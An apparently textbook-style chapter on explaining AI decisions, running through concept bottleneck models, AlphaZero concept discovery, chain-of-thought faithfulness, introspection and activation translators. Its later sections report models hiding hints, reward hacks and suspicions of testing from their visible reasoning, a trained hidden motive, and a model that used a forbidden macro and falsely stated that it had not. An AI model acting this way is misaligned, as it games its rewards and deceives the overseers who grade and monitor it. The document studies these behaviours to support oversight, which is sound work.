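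In one of the paper's scenarios, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer therapy helps patients. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and four against. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice, while the clinical trial found no added benefit, with 27.7% of patients responding to the combined treatment and 36.0% to the existing therapy alone. The argument depends on the assumption that results in mice carry over to people. GroundWork labels this assumption as inferred because none of the documents states it. The researcher then narrows the claim to mice.

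Vink and colleagues wrote this scenario themselves to show what the system can do. They also interviewed four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology. The experts pointed out that a piece of evidence can have a clear role in an argument and still deserve little weight, for instance if it is old or comes from a weak source. The interviews also revealed a tension between the system's fixed categories and the more flexible way experts work. Neither part of the evaluation measured whether people reach better conclusions with GroundWork than without it.

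In GroundWork, people's corrections also apply only to their own working graphs. The system keeps the graph it first extracted from the documents unchanged, so that several people can start from the same material and compare their analyses. If someone corrects an extraction error, a colleague who starts a new analysis will still get it.

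## What if the system uses concepts that people lack?

A loan officer can dispute a system's claim that "the debts are too high" only if both use "debts" to mean the same thing. Sreedharan and colleagues list a shared vocabulary as a requirement for explanation, and point out that many modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate into human terms. A system can't easily learn a person's terms by observation either. In their work on the warehouse robot, Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a learned model of the user may rest on a vocabulary that the user doesn't share.

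The bank has mostly escaped this problem so far, because its data are a table and someone named every column. Suppose it now buys a neural network that reads applicants' bank statements, each a list of several hundred transactions. No column says "steady income". The network turns the list into thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and then into a decision. Some pattern in the activations may do the work that a concept does for a person, and it can relate to the officers' concepts in three ways:

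- **Different names.** The developers call a pattern "inflow regularity", and it matches what officers call steady income. A glossary solves the problem.
- **Approximation.** The pattern is strong for most applicants with a steady income, but also for someone who moves the same sum between their own accounts every month.
- **No human word.** The pattern combines the timing and size of payments in a way that predicts lenders' decisions but that no lender has ever described.

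Networks can arrive at human concepts without human examples. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between chess players' concepts and the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on careful inspection. If so, a list matching a network's concepts to human terms will rarely be enough to explain its behaviour.

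### Building human concepts into the network

Developers can try to avoid the problem by training a network to use human concepts from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revisit a classic design with two steps:

1. A first network *g* turns the raw input *x* into a score for each named concept: *ĉ* = *g*(*x*).
2. A second model *f* turns the concept scores into the output: *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

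The training data must include labels for the concepts as well as the outcomes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* covers two tasks, grading arthritis in knee x-rays and identifying bird species from photographs through 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The main attraction is that people can correct the system's concept scores. A doctor who sees no bone spur in an x-ray can correct the score for bone spurs and check whether the predicted severity falls. An officer who knows that an applicant's income is steady could correct the score for "steady income", and the system would recalculate its decision. The concept contributions on the bank's diagram, by comparison, only summarise what a finished system does.

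All this depends on the scores meaning what their names suggest. The first network usually produces probabilities, and many designs pass these "soft" scores directly to the second model. Suppose that among applicants with a steady income, the network gives 0.9 to people in expensive neighbourhoods and 0.8 to people in cheap ones. Both scores round to "yes", but the second model can learn to approve at 0.9 and refuse at 0.8. An officer who sees a refusal next to "steady income: 0.8" will conclude that the income wasn't quite steady enough, when the decision depended on the neighbourhood.

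Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that soft scores carry about the output beyond what the yes-or-no concepts carry:

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is the uncertainty that remains about the output *y*, measured in bits. If the system approves half of the applicants with a steady income, knowing only that an applicant has a steady income leaves one bit of uncertainty. The exact score removes all of it, so the leakage for this group is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision.

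Leakage can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train both steps together, any information in the scores that helps predict the answer lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that leakage also occurs when developers train the steps one after the other, because the scores preserve some of the structure of the input. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts are "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". The dataset contains no 4s or 5s, so neither concept ever applies, but the soft scores still help predict whether a digit is odd or even.

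Rounding the scores to yes or no would fix that example, since two constant answers can't predict anything. But *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. For instance, if the first network wrongly answered "no savings" for many applicants from cheap neighbourhoods, its errors would give the second model information about the address even after rounding.

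Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the system less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes testing for it by training two simple classifiers to predict the outcome, one from the true concept labels and one from the network's scores. If the second classifier predicts better, the scores must contain information that the labels don't. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separately measures how much extra information a score carries about the outcome and about the other concepts.

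A low leakage score isn't enough, because a model can get one without using its concepts to predict the outcome. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs in a single training run. Extra information about the outcome was 0.052 for the basic design and 0.108 for the leakiest, but only 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the outcome from the image, not from its concepts. Anyone who read its concept scores as the reasons for its output would be wrong. The bank would also have to check that changing a score changes the decision.

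### Learning the user's words afterwards

A bottleneck has to be in place before training. For systems that already exist, Sreedharan and colleagues have developed a way to translate explanations into the user's vocabulary, and have applied it to problems including the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The planner here has only a simulator and an internal state that the user can't understand, whereas their earlier planners had rules that a person could read.

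Imagine a version of the Fetch robot like this. The user asks why it didn't drive off immediately, and the method would work roughly as follows:

1. The user names some concepts, such as "arm tucked", and picks out example situations in which each is true or false.
2. For each concept, the program trains a classifier that takes the robot's internal state and answers yes or no.
3. The program runs the simulator from many different states and records where driving works.
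4. It looks for a concept that is present whenever driving works and absent in the plan the user had in mind. The answer might be that driving needs a tucked arm.

The program has only a sample of states to learn from, so it should also report its confidence. Suppose the arm is tucked in half of all states, and the program starts by giving equal probability to "driving needs a tucked arm" and "the arm is irrelevant". If the arm is irrelevant, the chance that it is tucked in all five successful drives is 1/32. The probability that driving needs a tucked arm is then 1 / (1 + 1/32), or about 97%.

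The classifier can also be wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, the same five observations make the explanation 95% likely. If it then classified the arm as untucked during a sixth successful drive, that probability would fall to 79%. With a perfect classifier, the sixth observation would rule the explanation out.

These percentages are relative only to the explanations that the user's concepts can express. Fetch also crouches when it tucks its arm. If driving required only the crouch, and the user had supplied no concept for crouching, the program could still report with 97% confidence that driving requires a tucked arm. More samples of the same kind would only raise that figure. The program should therefore show users which concepts it considered, and it needs a way to request new ones when none of them fits.

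### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Both approaches start from concepts that people can name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any person, for concepts that nobody had named.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. The researchers picked positions in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had searched and rejected. A concept was a list of weights *v*, one for each activation in a layer of the network, that separated the two:

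minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the chosen and the rejected line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept includes little irrelevant information. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

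This produced many candidates, which had to pass two filters:

- **Can another program learn it?** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
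- **Is it new?** They tried to rebuild *v* from patterns in the network's activations, first using positions from AlphaZero's own games and then using positions from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both filters. The novelty filter selects concepts that are easier to find in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, but people may still know them. For example, a grandmaster may understand an idea and avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

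Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
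|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four on puzzles about the concept of provoking a weakness before improving one's own position. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to lure a pawn forward, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's advance exposed the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and still come out ahead.

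Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these counts, so the gain is probably still statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin than the reported figure implies.

It is also uncertain what the players learned, since they may just have discovered that the obvious move was usually wrong and started looking for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is less likely with top players, who look for unusual ideas all the time. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before the final test could resolve the question. The researchers ran this control on the student program but not on people. But the scores may understate what the players picked up.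 *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

Teaching by example suited these players, who have long practice in extracting ideas from positions, but it may not suit other people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples alone, but could apply it to new cases once they had a definition that a program had learned. AlphaZero's concepts come without definitions. An officer who received four bank statements and the network's decision on each would probably learn very little.

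### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues note that describing a new concept in ordinary language will make it sound like an old one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim conclude that people and machines need new words (neologisms). They accept that a long description might work instead, but it would be hard to talk about houses if we had to describe one every time. People can also combine a new word with other words. For example, someone with a word for what a language model treats as a good answer can ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short.

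Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the list for the new word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Everything else stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma in three small experiments:

- **Length.** The original model never met requests for answers of several hundred words. It did so much more often when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request.
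- **Variety.** The model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would include the right one 69% of the time. Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses would include the right number only about 20% of the time. A word trained to ask for different answers greatly improved this.
- **Gemma's idea of "good".** Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Requests for "extremely good" answers in this sense produced effusive ones, with an average score of 3.8 out of 5. Requests for the opposite tended to produce refusals and averaged 3.2.

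The first two experiments teach the model a human concept. Only the last goes from the model to people, which is the direction that matters for explanation, and its evidence is weak. Gemma gave most answers a score of 4, and nobody tested whether knowing the new word helped people predict Gemma's scores.

A follow-up that appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026 also looked at what the new words mean. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven kinds of answer and then asked the model for synonyms and descriptions. To check these, they put each one into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The table gives the share of the difference between normal answers and the training examples that each version reproduced:

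| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Overuses "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms worked even though they made no sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early trial, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and also shortened those of a different model, Gemini. Someone judging the synonym by its plausibility would have rejected it.

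The test can also pass a bad description. For example, the description for wrong answers told the model to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such a reply is certainly wrong, so the description scores well, but random text is probably not what the training examples had in common. The descriptions also weren't entirely the model's own. A stronger model wrote them from the first model's answers to a questionnaire, and could have based them on how those answers were written instead of what they reported.

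In these experiments, the model could read the new words but not use them. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained models to produce a new word as well as read it, for example to name the behaviour in an answer. They then used the word as a label for harmful training examples and removed it before deployment, so that users couldn't type it to bring the behaviour back. This worked well for reckless sports advice but failed for harassment and for agreeing with users' mistakes. So a new word can keep a concept separate from the English words around it, but not reliably.

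### When a familiar label misleads

A human label can make people believe they understand a machine concept when they have only named it. In 2017 OpenAI found a single activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think this label encourages people to assume the neuron agrees with human judgments of sentiment in cases nobody has checked. They would call the concept "sentiment_M", with the M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one.

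The reminder is useful but may not last. An officer who sees a low score for "stability_M" every day will soon read it as low stability. Tools that turn a network's internal activity into text have the same problem, because the text is made up of familiar words. Someone has to test any label against what the system does.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests asking a person to predict a concept's value on new cases. This tests simulatability for a concept instead of the final output. Prediction can't show whether the concept affects the output, because a network may contain a pattern that it never uses. To test that, researchers have to change the pattern. The 2023 version of the AlphaZero paper did this by shifting the activations towards a concept's weights while the program solved puzzles about that concept. AlphaZero then solved more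 of them, and the gain was largest for the concepts that the weights captured best. But people had already labelled these concepts, unlike the new ones that the grandmasters studied.

The bank could run both tests on its bank-statement network before using "steady income" in a letter. As with the officer's belief about short loan terms, it should choose cases where the two explanations differ, which here means statements that show either steady income or regular payments but not both. One example is a freelancer who earns about the same each quarter in irregular payments. Another is someone who transfers the same sum between their own accounts on the first of every month. If the network scores the second person higher, it is measuring the regularity of payments, and a letter that called this "steady income" would mislead the freelancer about why the bank refused them.

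## Can a language model explain its own behaviour?

Suppose the bank now has a language model read the application, make the decision and write the letter to the applicant. LIME, Shapley values and the bank's diagram all explain a trained system from outside, but the language model writes the explanation of its own decision. It writes fluently, uses words that applicants know, and answers follow-up questions.

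The fluency of a language model's self-explanations is a reason for caution. Language models learn to write explanations from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on ratings of their answers. A rater can judge whether an explanation is convincing, but usually cannot compare it with the calculations behind the model's decision. Training therefore favours plausible explanations, and researchers have to test separately whether they are also faithful to those calculations.

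### Three kinds of account

A language model can give an account of itself at different points, and each kind of account needs its own test:

| Kind of account | Example at the bank | Could it have influenced the decision? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | Steps that the model writes before it decides | Yes, because the model reads its own earlier words as it continues | Change or delete a step and see whether the decision changes |
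| Account given afterwards | The letter to the applicant | No | Check whether it predicts decisions on altered applications |
| Report about internal states | "I was comparing the loan with the house price as I read" | No | Set or measure the internal state and compare it with the report |

Researchers call visible reasoning a "chain of thought". It is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the decision may depend on it. But the model can also reach its decision internally and write steps that lead up to it, and a reader can't tell from the text which happened.

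### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does a simple sum. They replaced parts of the network with components that are easier to read, and drew a graph of which components influenced which. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two routes running in parallel:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. Something near 36 plus something near 60 is about 92.
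- The other works out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

Neither route is enough alone. Suppose the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and here it is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph contained no such procedure.

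The language model's explanation comes from a conceptual model of addition. Carrying is an explicit method that people share, teach and write down, and the language model learned to describe it from their writing. The two parallel routes that produced the output belong to the machine learning model. A reader who believes the explanation ends up with a mental model that fits the arithmetic but not how the system did it. The explanation is still useful as a justification of the output, because anyone can follow the carrying and confirm that 95 is correct.

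The graph is also a simplification, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that a model can be wrong about how it did a very simple calculation, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can measure how often a model's explanations omit a real influence by adding the influence themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to answer multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning, and added a bias to the prompt. In one version, the user said which answer they suspected was correct. In another, the correct answer to every worked example was "(A)". The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. Of 426 explanations that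 supported the biased answer, only one mentioned the bias. The others gave arguments about the question itself.

People can also fail to mention what influenced their choices. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

The models of 2023 had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) repeated the test on models that had it. They asked each question with and without a hint, kept the cases where the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, and counted how often the visible reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An overseer would especially want to know about some of the hints,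 such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model in six environments that rewarded it for choosing a particular wrong answer. The model learned to exploit this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

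The bank could run the same kind of test by adding a note to a copy of an application, such as "a colleague expects this one to be refused", and seeing whether the decision changes. If the model now refuses the applicant and the letter mentions only debts, the letter has left out the note that changed the decision. It may also be unsound if the debts would not have led to a refusal without the note.

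Results from experiments with hints may not generalise, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing any steps and so can easily leave the hint out. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, argue that when a task is too hard to do without writing anything down, the model has to write the important steps where people can read them. On this view, visible reasoning is more reliable for harder decisions.

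This protects the reader less when a model can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A mortgage decision was probably never hard enough to require a model to write out its steps, so the bank should not rely on this protection.

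### Predicting the model from its own explanation

Hints test one influence at a time, and only influences a researcher has thought of. A broader test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) adapted counterfactual simulation for this purpose in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say penguins can fly too. If it then says penguins can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers were right.

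The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second language model writes related questions.
3. A person, or another language model, uses the explanation to infer what the first model would answer, and skips any question for which the explanation implies nothing.
4. The researchers compare these inferences with the model's real answers.

The share of correct inferences is the explanation's precision. Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is how varied the questions covered by the explanation are. Generality matters because an explanation can be precise while covering very few cases. Suppose the bank's letter says that the loan was more than four times the applicant's income. If the bank wrote ten altered applications, some above that ratio and some below, and the model's decision matched the letter's rule on seven of them, the precision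 would be 70%. A letter that said "we refused this exact application" would have 100% precision but cover only one case.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave explanations with low precision, and the explanations people found more plausible were not more precise. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models on human approval may not be enough to fix this.

Later results are better. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that self-explanations consistently improved predictions by both people and language models, although the gain depended on how the researchers wrote the new questions and on how capable the predictor was. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 recent models on 7,000 altered cases from health, business and ethics. They report the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

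gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 60% of the time without explanations and 70% with them, the explanations remove 0.10 / 0.40 of its errors, a gain of 25%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of its answers, even when those models were stronger.

Mayne and colleagues take this last result as evidence of self-knowledge. It may be, but a model could have this advantage without observing its own workings. The same training produced both the answer and the explanation, so the considerations in the explanation are likely to influence the model's answers in similar cases. Two people who grew up together can often predict each other for the same reason. For the bank, the source of the advantage matters less than whether the letters predict decisions.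 Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were badly misleading, and at that rate the bank would send many badly misleading letters.

### Is self-knowledge possible at all?

Some researchers think that the way a model produces these explanations prevents them from being faithful. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text, which doesn't refer to the parameters or activations that produced the output. If the model has no access to that information, Sarkar writes, it cannot report it, even when the user asks for the answer and the explanation together. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe.

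As an example of the harm, Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases.

The argument's conclusion depends on whether its "if" clause is true. When a language model writes an explanation, it can use the activations it computed for the earlier words as well as the words themselves, so it has access to traces of how it reached its output. The addition example shows that a model may repeat a textbook method instead of using these traces, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model ever uses them.

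The results so far conflict. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained language models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second letter. One model, Llama 70B, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models whether sentences were grammatical and which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Part of the difference may be because only Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task.

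Both studies compare a model's statements with its behaviour. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), changed the internal state directly:

1. Record a model's activations as it reads about a concept, and subtract its average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers that stands for the concept.
2. Add these numbers to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.
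3. Ask the model whether it notices an injected thought, and what the thought is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. In one case, Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported something related to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable injection strength and layer. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

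Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which published the paper, summarises the result as evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. The absence of false alarms makes the result hard to dismiss as guessing. But the model missed four out of five internal events, so its reports are of little use to someone who needs to know whether a particular event occurred.

Another of Lindsey's experiments partly supports Sarkar. The researchers forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. When they also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations before that point, it tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for choosing it. The reason was made up, but the model's reply about whether it meant the word seems to have depended on a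 real trace of its earlier state, since changing the trace changed the reply.

A model's reports about itself also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model, which then almost always denied that anything had happened. Its middle layers still contained clear signs of the injection, but these faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how a language model might detect such changes, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial of an internal state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent.

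Plunkett and colleagues (2025) report the result closest to the bank's problem in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o to choose between loans, flats or holidays according to randomly generated weights for each attribute. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the model gave answers that tracked the real weights, and extra training made its reports more accurate. Since the weights were random, the model could not have taken them from what people usually say about loans. However, these were simple preferences that the researchers had trained into the model, and a model may be less able to report its ordinary reasons for refusing a mortgage.

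So Sarkar is mostly right about what users get by default, but "cannot" is too strong. Sarkar proposes that a model asked for an explanation should first state that it is incapable of explaining its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. The arguments are a good idea. For a spreadsheet formula, as Sarkar points out, users need to know what the formula does, and they can check this whatever went on inside the network. But the disclaimer now overstates the case, and a refused applicant needs to know the actual reason, not just arguments. The bank could instead write that the letter may not match how the model decided, and give the precision it measured in its own tests.

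### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's reports about itself are unreliable, another option is to train a separate program to read its activations. *Natural language autoencoders* are the most developed version of this idea. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the researchers start with three copies of one language model:

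- The **target** stays as it is and supplies the activations.
- The **verbalizer** learns to turn one activation, a long list of numbers, into a few short paragraphs of text.
- The **reconstructor** sees only that text and learns to recover the original list of numbers.

Nobody knows the right translation of an activation, so nobody can mark the text directly. The researchers reward the verbalizer when the reconstructor comes close:

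minimise the average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbalizer's text, and AR(*z*) is the reconstruction. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the fraction is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The finished translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A verbalizer that starts from nothing produces nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by another Claude model, which had read passages of text and described what a language model would need to keep track of. This training alone gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. Because of this training, the translations inherit some of their style, and probably some of their assumptions, from one language model's guesses about another.

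### Checking the translations

A text can allow a good reconstruction without being true, because training could lead the verbalizer and the reconstructor to use a private code in which, for example, a remark about the weather stands for something about tax. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

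The researchers also edited translations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The translation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house". The verse was sometimes odd, but the result is evidence that the translation described a plan the model was using.

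Another check is to compare the translations with the results of a different method. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, the same method that revealed the two routes for adding numbers, showed the same thing.

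False claims are also common in the translations, and did not become rarer with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the passage, but they have no similar way to check statements about the model's motives, and don't know how often those statements are wrong.

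One important use of these translations is to find suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, the translations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations. These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how strong the suspicion is. On one test, the method found less suspicion than the model openly wrote, partly because the researchers translated only 50 words or word fragments from each long answer.

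In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It usually failed, but it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translations, compared with less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

Other translators make different compromises. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, so the bank could ask directly whether the model's activations represented the applicant's neighbourhood. But the way a question is worded can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering models of this kind, simple changes of wording moved the scores by about ten percentage points, and the models sometimes confidently gave invented reasons. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe and improve the Jacobian lens, which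 reads out concepts from a model's middle layers with a single linear calculation per layer. Such a simple calculation is less capable of fabricating content, but it produces a list of concepts rather than an explanation.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully explaining the mechanisms inside a network, but now prioritises safety work that could be useful sooner. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic now runs monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

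Translations would be a good source of hypotheses for the bank. If translations of refused applications kept mentioning the neighbourhood, the bank should change the address on copies of those applications and see whether the decisions change. It should not send an applicant a letter giving the address as the reason based on a translation alone.

### A teacher that keeps a model of its student

Kim and colleagues propose *agentic interpretability* in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. It treats explanation as teaching, whereas the approaches discussed so far treat an explanation as a text to check. Over several turns, the language model infers what the user knows and has misunderstood, and uses this to decide what to explain next. It also volunteers information that the user may not know to ask for. The aim is to give the user a better mental model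 of the language model.

Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but has trouble with slow positional play, and choose puzzles accordingly. Unlike the grandmasters in the real study, the player could also ask questions. The paper's other examples are also hypothetical.

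This resembles model reconciliation, except that a language model has no formal list of true statements about itself to draw corrections from. If someone asks how it adds, it may teach them the carrying method with well-chosen exercises, even if it adds in a different way.

Explanation through conversation is also hard to evaluate. Each user's replies shape the conversation, so two people with the same question may learn very different things, and researchers can't easily repeat an experiment. Unlike a diagram on the wall, a conversation also leaves no shared document for a group to criticise. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that the user can correct and share. This would help the bank's officers compare what the model had told each of them.

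A more serious problem is that a model explaining itself may have an interest in what the user believes. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach relies on a cooperative model, and that methods which inspect a network directly may suit high-stakes uses better. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw this as a limited period in which to learn from them. That period now looks shorter. Lindsey mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. In one training task that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Translations of its activations suggested that it added the line to mislead whoever graded the work.

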